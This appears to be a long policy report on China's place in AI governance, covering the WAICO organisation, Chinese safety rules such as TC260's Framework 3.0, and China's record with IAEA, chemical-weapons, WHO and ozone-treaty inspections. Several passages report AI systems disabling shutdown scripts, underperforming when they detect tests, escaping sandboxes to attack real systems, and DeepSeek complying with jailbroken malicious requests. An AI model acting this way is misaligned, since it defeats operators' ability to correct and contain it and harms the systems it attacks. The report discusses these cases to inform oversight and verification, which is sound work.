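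It is unclear whether the treaty is now in force. The Russian site Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November as the effective date of both the treaty and Russia's own decree, so the date may apply only to Russia's approval. Members have nonetheless met in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit.

### What the agreement covers

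The official summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. In this description, which is broad enough to fit almost any activity, WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and "global governance" so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair direction.

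WAICO's three main functions are to harmonise technical standards, enable AI systems to work with each other, and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, a body that coordinates communications policy among mostly post-Soviet states. Klerk.ru adds that WAICO will help members exchange technology, align their national AI strategies, run joint research and bring AI into industry and medicine. Kazakhstan's government, in a description of the draft that Zakon.kz (2026) published, included common approaches to governance and safe development, "exclusively" for civilian purposes.

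None of these accounts mentions a power to make binding rules, test models or inspect data centres. They also don't describe how the organisation's members vote, what governing organs it has or who funds it. These are summaries, so the treaty may contain more. But a right to inspect AI laboratories would be its most important clause, and it's hard to believe that all of these bodies would have failed to mention it.

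| Job of a watchdog | What WAICO's members have described | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting safety standards | Common technical standards; common approaches to safe development | A duty on states or companies to follow them |
| Testing models | Nothing | Evaluators, and access to models before release |
| Verification | Nothing | Inspectors, and a procedure for violations |
| Calling governments together | Meetings of members | An agreed danger threshold, and the United States |

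WAICO comes closest to replacing a watchdog on standards, but technical standards differ from safety standards. For example, a rule that lets two companies' systems exchange data does not stop either system from escaping its test environment.

China has started some international work on testing, but outside WAICO. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative in July at a UN telecoms agency's summit in Geneva. It asked organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Pooling these methods would have been an obvious job for WAICO, whose founders met about a week later.

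The limit to civilian purposes is also a problem, because the same model can serve a hospital and an army. A government could exempt the systems that most worry its rivals by calling them military. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian diplomat urged countries to take military AI seriously and accused the United States and Israel of using it in their war against Iran. If Kazakhstan's description is right, WAICO could do little about military uses of AI.

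Iran also proposed a department for AI ethics, and one of its officials said some members had received the idea well. Such a department might eventually write safety standards. But the Iranian delegation emphasised affordable access to computing power and models at least as much, which is probably closer to what most members wanted.

Even with inspectors, WAICO would have the wrong membership for a watchdog. China is the only country in the group with notable AI capabilities, as The Indian Express pointed out. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's scientific panel, which found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Even if every country except the United States joined, WAICO would cover only about a quarter of that computing power. With its current members, its inspectors would mostly check Chinese companies.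 Washington would be unlikely to trust their reports, because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps its treaty documents.

### Does membership divide the world into blocs?

Reuters counted ten African and twelve Asian countries among the 29 founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* has the full list. Supercar Blondie is a motoring and technology site, but its list matches Reuters' totals. India is not on the list, and no G7 or EU country joined.

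Three of WAICO's founders, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, were among the 20 countries that signed the Call two months later. None of the eight countries that joined WAICO at the end of July was among the Call's first signatories. Kazakhstan had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group, three weeks before it joined WAICO.

These governments could join China's organisation, WAICO, and still ask for a body with a role in verification. That is a good sign for a watchdog, because some of WAICO's members want something it doesn't offer. Kazakhstan said it joined to exchange good practice, build up its AI capacity and narrow the technology gap, none of which requires it to take Beijing's side against anyone.

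The overlap is still weak evidence that the blocs would stay open under pressure. A government can easily sign all three texts, because none appears to require anything that another forbids. The decision would be harder if one group demanded loyalty or withheld a benefit from members of another. None of the countries in the overlap has a frontier developer, and neither the United States nor China has joined a group led by the other.

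### The contest for members

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. It began with seven countries (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and had 25 signatories by August 2026. Its declaration isn't binding. The department has offered money for a system that would record where chips and minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. None of this involves checking whether AI models are safe, so Pax Silica is no more a watchdog than WAICO is.

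At a Pax Silica summit in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. ChinaTechNews.com reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the signatories against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was undated, had not been sent by mid-August, and did not mention China or WAICO. WAICO is fairly obviously the target, but an unsent draft shows only what some officials were considering, not what the American government has decided.

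There is a reasonable case for the letter. Pax Silica exists partly to protect supply chains from Chinese pressure, and its members might share information they wouldn't want a partner to discuss in Shanghai. That argument is much weaker for a safety watchdog, which couldn't check Chinese laboratories if China stayed out.

China, by contrast, has invited almost everyone. In October it asked the European Commission to join WAICO, according to unnamed sources cited by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur and relayed by Zerkalo.az. The Commission then briefed experts from the member states. The Commission had already joined Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU, so accepting would put the EU in both groups.

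The following month China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the *People's Daily* that China would welcome the United States as a member too, as UA.News reported in *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China risks very little with these invitations, because every new member adds to the standing of an organisation it founded and hosts. Xie's offer is the reverse of Chris Lehane's suggestion that China join an American-led body.

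### Development club, standard-setter or rival?

WAICO currently looks most like a development club. In November Guo said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the Global South (mostly poorer countries outside the West). Those countries do want this. The organisers of the UN's first global dialogue on AI, held in July, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. *China Plants The Flag*, from the newsletter aicentral, cites an academic study that compared WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies. None of the eight run by Western or like-minded countries had put development at the centre of its work.

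If this is all WAICO is, it barely competes with a watchdog, just as the World Bank barely competes with the IAEA. Its resources also seem modest so far. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Even if only WAICO's 37 other members shared them, each country would get about 27 places a year.

WAICO could have much more influence if its members adopt Chinese technology. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without having authority over anyone. Suppose a health ministry builds its software on a free Chinese open-weight model and sends its engineers to China for training. The ministry then has a reason to buy products that work with that software and to support international standards that match it. Once enough ministries have done the same, Chinese practice becomes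 the standard without a vote.

Alibaba's Qwen models are widely used, with more than three billion downloads in six months, according to Hugging Face figures cited by ChinaTechNews.com. Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million across 2026. Developers have also made more than 300,000 modified versions of Qwen. But they chose Qwen without any help from WAICO, and download counts don't measure how many governments depend on the model.

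Other members hope to use the organisation to sell their own technology. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that taking part would help promote Russian AI products abroad (72news.ru, 2026). The Indian Express noted that China's earlier alternatives to Western institutions, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, had limited success, but thought China had a better chance in AI because the rules are still unwritten.

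This route to influence would affect a watchdog even if China never opposed one. Members would already be used to the same documentation requirements and safeguards, so a later safety standard that conflicted with them would be expensive to adopt. If those shared practices were good, they would make the watchdog's job easier.

Part of the case that WAICO is a rival is that China created it outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), even though Chinese officials call the UN the main channel for AI governance. Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as part of an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi said countries should oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, plainly a criticism of the United States.

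In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), António Guterres calls WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. That initiative promised support for UN talks on an international institution. If Beijing also sees WAICO as the result of that promise, it could tell anyone proposing a watchdog that the institution already exists. But Guterres was being polite to his hosts, and he welcomed the Call two months later, so he evidently didn't think WAICO had settled the matter.

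For now, the rivalry depends more on how the United States and China treat membership than on what WAICO does. If the State Department sent its letter and intends to act on it, a country like Kazakhstan might have to leave one group to stay in another. A future watchdog would then lose some of the few governments that both count as partners.

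## Which safety and ethical standards does China share with other states?

China and most other states agree, at least on paper, that humans should stay in control of AI, that developers should test their systems, and that criminals should be kept from misusing them. They disagree about political speech, surveillance and what rights citizens have against the state. States so far follow few standards on the most dangerous abilities of frontier AI, so a state outside the watchdog would have little to undercut there. China, for example, has binding rules on what a chatbot may say, but so far mostly advice on what to do about a model that breaks out of its test environment.

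### The ethical texts

The widest agreement is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the UN agency's 193 members, including China, adopted in November 2021. The United States wasn't a member at the time. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles that the United States helped write and China has never adhered to. A month later the G20, which includes both countries, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. So both governments have accepted much the same short list of principles, which covers growth, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability.

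An expert committee under China's science ministry issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI in September 2021. The newest Chinese text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

| Subject | UNESCO, 2021 | OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | China's ethical norms, 2021 | Framework 3.0, 2026 |
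|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans keep life-and-death decisions | People can override or shut down a harmful system | Users can refuse, leave or stop an AI system at any time | AI always stays under human control |
| Testing | Test systems that threaten human rights before release | Manage risk throughout a system's life | Monitor quality and assess use | Test throughout a system's life |
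| Misuse | Prevent harm and vulnerability to attack | Address deliberate misuse | No illegal use or threat to national security | Prevent abuse, including automated cyberattacks |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance or social scoring | Protect privacy | Protect privacy; no ban on state surveillance | Protect personal data |
| Political content | Protect free expression | Counter disinformation while respecting free expression | No specific rule | Treat content that threatens "ideological security" as a risk |
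| Rights | Human rights and freedoms | Human rights and democratic values | Human rights, alongside national ethics and the public interest | Lawful rights of the public; sovereignty of states |

The texts are closest on human control, and the Chinese norms of 2021 are more concrete than UNESCO's because they give ordinary users the right to switch an AI system off. But in China "control" has several meanings. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July speech pointed out that "controllable" AI can mean AI that is politically obedient, secure against hackers or made in China. Xi's phrase in that speech, "loss of control", is narrower and closer to what Western researchers worry about. DigiChina called it his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, but was not sure that Chinese leaders share the worry about models pursuing their own goals.

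UNESCO's recommendation also shows that a state can endorse a standard without following it. China accepted a sentence saying that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, yet its police still use facial recognition on an enormous scale. No government that adopted the recommendation agreed to inspections of its surveillance systems.

The disagreement over rights is partly about who holds them. UNESCO and the OECD mainly protect individuals. The annex on trustworthy AI in Framework 3.0 includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary. TC260 also lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk "inherent" in AI, a classification few American officials would accept.

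TC260 worries about technology escaping both from humans and from the order of state and society, although the same commentary argued that Americans fear the first and China fears the second. A watchdog could leave ideology to national governments and deal only with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That would be harder if it relied on Chinese safety certificates, because most of the testing behind them is about content.

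### What Chinese law checks before a release

China mainly regulates AI services that companies offer to the public. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people has had to file details of the algorithm and a risk assessment with the CAC. Since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot or image generator with the same potential has also needed a security assessment, and in practice it can't launch until officials are satisfied. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished these rules, which is decent evidence that Beijing can delay a product when it wants to.

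TC260 set out how to run the assessment in a February 2024 technical document, which it later turned into a national standard. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and samples the model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, breaches of personal rights and inaccuracy in sensitive services.

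In the introduction, TC260 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. None of the 31 risks covers those abilities. The pass mark would also be too lenient for them. Failing one time in ten is a nuisance when the concern is censorship, but it would be catastrophic if the model were explaining how to make a pathogen.

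A larger gap is that the 2023 rules don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were experimental, and a Chinese laboratory would not have needed this assessment before running similar agents internally.

| Rule | Status | Main risks | Loss of control, cyberattack or biological weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
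| Algorithm filing | Binding since March 2022 | Influence on opinion, unfair treatment of users | No |
| Generative AI measures | Binding since August 2023 | Political and illegal content, bias, personal data | A general warning in the 2024 technical document |
| Labelling of generated content | Binding since September 2025 | Fraud and disinformation | No |
| Agent policy | Issued May 2026 | Agents exceeding their instructions, poisoned data | "Operational loss of control" |
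| Rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Emotional dependence, harm to minors | No |
| Mandatory standard for agents | In drafting | Safety of AI agents | Probably, but the text isn't final |
| Framework 3.0 | Guidance since September 2026 | Almost every kind of AI risk | Loss of control and cyberattack, with no legal duty |

China's labelling rules require companies to put a visible mark on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. An inspector could check compliance with an ordinary computer, but labelling has almost nothing to do with the risks that led people to propose a watchdog.

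China has no comprehensive AI law that would fill the gaps. The State Council, its cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Experts have since written their own drafts, which have no legal force. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, covered them in October 2026. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law from January 2026. It provides for research support and better monitoring of risks but sets no test for developers to pass. A standards body has also issued guidelines for AI emergencies, which mention frontier risks only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China*.

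This may change with agents. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao described the rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI that China introduced in July 2026 as a move from broad principles to detailed, operational ones. Under the May policy, developers have to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users keep the final decision. CNA describes these as requirements but doesn't mention any penalty.

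The mandatory standard would be stronger. Concordia AI's Brian Tse told CNA it would be the world's first for agent safety. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that officials had recently approved the project, and that standard setters had published separate draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. The mandatory standard could still mostly cover leaked data and stolen passwords. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* noted that an earlier Chinese standards report on agents concentrated on such everyday problems, though the report's drafters also proposed limits on autonomy and ways for humans to intervene.

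### What Framework 3.0 says about losing control

TC260 has published a version of its framework every September since 2024, and each has been more explicit about loss of control. The first said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would acquire resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for power. The second added a sudden leap in intelligence beyond what anyone expected. Those were hypothetical scenarios, but Version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, includes actual examples.

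In the preface, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn to improve themselves recursively. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Altman and Pachocki gave a similar reason for proposing an organisation that could slow development. TC260 doesn't propose a slowdown in its preface or its principles, and it calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

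TC260 describes misbehaving models much as a Western safety laboratory might. Drawing on industry reports, it cites models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others detected tests and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated environment and attacked real systems to improve their test scores. TC260 doesn't name a company, but the last case closely resembles the OpenAI breach.

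This is probably more than diplomatic language, since a committee that writes technical standards has little reason to describe shutdown scripts just to please other countries.

The framework has little legal force. In a state television interview republished by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng agreed that the framework isn't compulsory but called it a "ruler" that regulators can use to measure companies. The foreign ministry described its contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A Chinese company wouldn't break the law by ignoring the framework, but it might find it harder to get the CAC's approval for a later product.

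Outside verification of AI safety in China is still partly a plan. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), one of the framework's drafters described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In the same report, the CAC official Wang Zhiwei said China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

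TC260 says in its principles that China should work on agreed norms for "catastrophic" AI risks. It wants to use WAICO and similar platforms to coordinate rules and standards with other countries. A watchdog's negotiators could cite both passages in talks with Beijing, but they would still have to write the norms.

### The Chinese association and its foreign counterparts

The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the safety institutes abroad, appeared in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that this was soon after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, when China was giving more priority to exploiting AI. The association's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that launched the testing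 initiative in Geneva.

The association's members are serious institutions, and some of them test models, but the association itself is a network with no known power to demand a model from a developer or delay a release. Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel developers either, but it has its own technical staff and budget and publishes findings under its own name. A foreign government that wanted a Chinese test result would probably have to ask a member such as CAICT, or the CAC, which has the legal authority the association lacks.

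CAICT's published results would not help much. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, CAICT's safety benchmark was supposed to cover subjects such as a model's "appeal for power" and hostility to humanity, but the May 2025 update reported only hallucinations, meaning invented facts. All 15 models in CAICT's later hallucination tests made things up more than 10% of the time. CAICT may have run the more alarming tests and kept the results private, which would leave nobody abroad able to compare them.

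Members of the international network of safety institutes run joint tests and find out where their methods disagree. China is not a member, so researchers there have to get that experience some other way. Foreign institutes can still test open-weight Chinese models without the network's permission. In August 2026, the British institute's researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed their testing sandbox, CNA reported. Open weights let other countries examine Chinese models more closely than some American ones, although usually only after release.

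### Do Chinese companies follow similar practices?

The leading American developers publish frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond when a model has them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added harmful manipulation to Google DeepMind's list, which already included cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down, the same behaviour that TC260 describes. OpenAI and Anthropic have comparable frameworks.

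Chinese companies have published much less of this kind. The closest equivalent is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed in July 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that developers shouldn't cross. Neither is a commercial developer on the scale of Alibaba or DeepSeek, and their framework doesn't bind those companies.

Safety practice has moved faster than written standards. In August 2026, Z.ai, formerly known as Zhipu, delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and admitted that it could not control how people changed the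 model after publication. An American framework would also call for holding back a model because it is good at hacking, although a delay only gives defenders more time.

Concordia AI has also reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their objectives, and limits on using Kimi for cyber offence. These measures are encouraging, but they are voluntary and the companies could reverse them at any time.

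Test results are harder to compare. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek has since replaced that model. The centre is part of a government that competes with China, which may have biased its choice of questions, but the gap was so large that bias probably doesn't explain all of it.

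Concordia AI found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it said its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These findings don't support a simple division between careful American companies and careless Chinese ones. OpenAI had a published framework when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so having a framework is poor evidence that a company can contain what it builds.

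### What an inspector could check

Containment, the main demand of the scientists' October letter, is the most promising common standard. Inspectors can check it by examining a machine's network connections and logs, without resolving disagreements about socialist values. China hasn't adopted an air-gap rule, but on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape a sandbox and attack real systems, a failure that such a rule would prevent.

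A rule that an agent must stop when its operator tells it to is also testable. Evaluators could give the agent a long task, order a shutdown at random points and count how often it obeys. According to OhmyNews, the annex on agents in Framework 3.0 recommends that agents ask a human before a high-risk action, and evaluators could check this too. But some models behave better when they detect a test, as TC260 warns, so a good result would need support from records of how the agent behaves in ordinary use. Companies will be less willing to show those records.

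Governments are further from agreeing on how to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They could share the questions and methods, but they would need to decide what score is too dangerous and what a developer must then do. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold there to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological and other weapons of mass destruction among these risks. A Chinese company must comply with the Act if it offers such a model in the EU, but it has no equivalent duty in China. This is the clearest case so far of a standard that a developer could avoid by staying out of the EU market.

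Nearly all of these texts use the terms "human-centred", "fair" and "trustworthy", which are too vague for anyone to verify. In China Daily, one Chinese expert presented Framework 2.0 as a move towards international norms because it used ideas such as trustworthy AI. The expert may be right, but if two governments promise trustworthy AI and one removes criticism of its leaders while the other protects it, an inspector could not decide which had broken the promise.

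## How has China treated inspection under other treaties?

China has let international inspectors into its civilian chemical plants more than 500 times, but it has never opened its nuclear weapons programme to inspection. It has mostly accepted checks on civilian sites under rules that other major powers also follow. It has resisted checks on its armed forces and inquiries that might end with a public finding against the government. The United States has refused or abandoned several similar checks, so a Chinese refusal doesn't always reflect something peculiar to China.

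### Nuclear safeguards

China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984, according to the IAEA. In 1985 it became the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to offer any of its civilian sites for inspection. The offer surprised other delegates, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China probably made it largely because it wanted to buy foreign reactors, and the sellers wanted to know where their technology would end up. The safeguards agreement took effect in 1989, and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992.

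In 2002 China became the first nuclear-armed state to bring an "additional protocol" into force, according to Wang's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards*. But China's protocol, like Russia's, does not give inspectors "complementary access", the right to visit places beyond the usual inspection points to look for undeclared work. Protocols in countries without nuclear weapons include this right, as do the American, British and French ones. The United States was the first of these five nuclear-armed states to host such a visit.

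Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* lists three Chinese sites under safeguards in 2019: a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant. France and Britain also had three each, and Russia and the United States had one each. These counts slightly overstate China's relative openness to inspection, because the United States has put nearly all its civilian sites on the list from which the IAEA may choose.

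The five nuclear-weapon states can also withdraw material from safeguards. For 2019, the IAEA reported that the four other than China had withdrawn nothing from the selected sites, which implies that China had withdrawn something. China's agreement allowed this. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a government remove a model from inspection just when the model became worth inspecting.

China accepts outside review of its nuclear safety more readily than inspection of its weapons. In 2025 it asked for a full IAEA review of how it regulates its reactors, and the 24-member team included an American expert, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. Such reviewers advise the regulator and don't look for cheating, but an AI watchdog could begin with this kind of visit.

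### Chemical weapons

The strongest evidence that China can accept foreign inspectors comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons for every member. Governments declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit, compare the declaration with the equipment and records, and sometimes take samples. To protect trade secrets, a plant can negotiate over what the inspectors see.

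China had received 701 inspections from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The white paper says no other member has received more. China's count could be self-serving, but the OPCW has a record of every visit and could easily contradict it.

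About a quarter of these inspections are weak evidence of China's willingness to be inspected. In September 2024, OPCW (2024) counted 168 inspections in China of chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned there during the Second World War. Beijing wants those visits because the convention obliges Japan to pay for destroying the weapons and, according to the white paper, Japan has missed four deadlines.

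The industrial inspections are better evidence, although China has complained about them. When Covid controls interrupted the inspections, the OPCW's director-general blamed China. China (2022) called this "inconsistent with the facts" and asked the organisation to respect its pandemic rules. It later accepted inspections in consecutive weeks and opened five temporary points of entry to help clear the backlog.

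In a position paper the following year, China (2023) asked for less "arbitrary discretion" in how inspectors judge their findings and fewer repeat visits to plants making certain chemicals with growing commercial uses, such as flame retardants. It also proposed counting some plants as uninspected if their first inspection was long ago, which would send more inspectors to other countries. A government with a large chemical industry would want all of this even if it had nothing to hide. China had also compiled a public catalogue of about 9,000 chemicals, checked jointly with the OPCW, to help companies make accurate declarations. China was trying to make inspections less burdensome and more predictable without ending them.

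### Where China has refused or set limits

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and until then nobody can demand an on-site inspection. China signed in September 1996 but has never ratified. Although it has not yet accepted inspections under the treaty, it has let the treaty's organisation certify six monitoring stations on its territory, five of them since December 2016 and another in August 2025. These stations help to detect explosions anywhere in the world. The United States hasn't ratified either, which gives each government an excuse to wait for the other.

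China has been firmer about its nuclear arsenal. In 2019 and 2020, the first Trump administration pressed it to join arms talks with Russia. Beijing refused, arguing that the United States and Russia had far more warheads. This objection was reasonable when American officials put China's stockpile in the low 200s, but by 2024 they put it above 600. In the white paper, China still calls on the countries with the largest arsenals to make "verifiable" cuts first, while maintaining that its own transparency should be voluntary. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) wrote that detailed Chinese transparency "was never likely".

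Washington and Beijing held arms-control consultations in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides hadn't yet discussed inspections. The suspension shows how easily an unrelated dispute can end talks, and a similar dispute could also end the AI incident channel.

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, the United States wanted outsiders to check whether China was cutting emissions as it had promised. China had set its targets voluntarily and was paying for the work itself, and it saw international verification as an intrusion. Under the compromise, each developing country would check its own domestic measures and report them for "international consultations and analysis" that would respect its sovereignty. China later joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which international experts review every country's reports. Those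 experts can ask questions and point out gaps, but they cannot punish a country or search its power stations. China accepted more outside review when the process was gentle and applied to rich countries as well.

The inquiry into the origin of Covid-19 went worse. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must report a potential international health emergency and answer questions from the World Health Organization (WHO), but the WHO has no right to enter a country. A team of foreign scientists visited Wuhan in early 2021 and studied the outbreak with Chinese colleagues. The WHO's director-general said the visitors had difficulty getting raw data. In July he proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China's deputy health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan and said it showed "arrogance toward science". Four years later, the WHO's advisers said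 they still lacked genetic sequences from early patients and information about the laboratories' work and biosafety.

This is the most worrying precedent for an AI watchdog, which would have to investigate accidents as well as make routine visits. It is also an extreme case, because millions of people had died, American politicians were demanding compensation, and the inspectors would have arrived with a suspect already in mind. Few governments would cooperate fully in those circumstances, though some would probably have shared more data than China did.

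China has ignored a binding ruling under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in a case that involved a tribunal rather than inspectors. The convention, which China has joined, lets a tribunal hear some disputes even when one side objects. The Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea in 2013, and China refused to take part, arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. In 2016 the tribunal rejected the legal basis for China's claim to historic rights across most of the sea. The convention has no means of enforcing that ruling. An AI treaty that relied on compulsory rulings could fail in the same way even if its inspectors did everything right.

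### How scientists caught the banned gas CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to stop producing it worldwide by 2010. Each government reports its own production, and the treaty gives no one a general right to search a member's factories.

In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Old foam and refrigeration equipment leak the gas, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so somebody was evidently producing new CFC-11.

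Remote stations measure air that has mixed over long distances, so their readings could show that global CFC-11 emissions were rising but not where. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan are closer to the source and take frequent readings. When the wind carries industrial pollution past one of them, the CFC-11 reading jumps above the background level. The jumps at Gosan grew larger after 2012, so the new emissions had to be fairly near.

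Scientists then used weather records to simulate how a plume from each part of the region would travel, and looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched the readings. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' own account in Dialogue Earth, reported that the increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions from eastern China roughly doubled, and were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012.

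That increase explained 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest remains unexplained because too few stations were in the right places to locate it.

Foam traps most of the gas for years, so production of CFC-11 far exceeded emissions. The treaty's technical experts estimated undisclosed production at 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes between 2007 and 2019, according to *CFC-11*, a summary from the UN Environment Programme. This figure is worldwide, so it should not all be attributed to China.

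The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, gathered evidence that air measurements couldn't provide. Its undercover investigators found 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces using CFC-11, according to the group's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*.

Beijing's response combined denial with real enforcement. In 2018 the authorities raided two illegal factories, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop, inspected 1,172 companies and fined six for using CFC-11. But when the study naming Shandong and Hebei appeared in May 2019, a centre at China's environment ministry called significant consumption of CFC-11 in the country "impossible" (Hou, 2019, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*). That month, officials destroyed a third factory.

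By October the government was telling other treaty members much more. China (2019) described inspections of another 656 companies, and instant tests flagged samples from 37 of them. The government had also put supervisors, working two-week shifts, inside all 16 plants that generate carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Producers of a related gas offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production. China also invited the Environmental Investigation Agency to its ozone day event, and some of the guests visited factories.

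China's seizures of CFC-11 still account for very little of the estimated illegal production. China seized 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018, China Daily reported, while the treaty's experts estimated that 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year were produced illegally worldwide. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency pointed out in Cooling Post that the three factories were far too small to produce that much. Either China missed most of the producers, or they closed before inspectors arrived.

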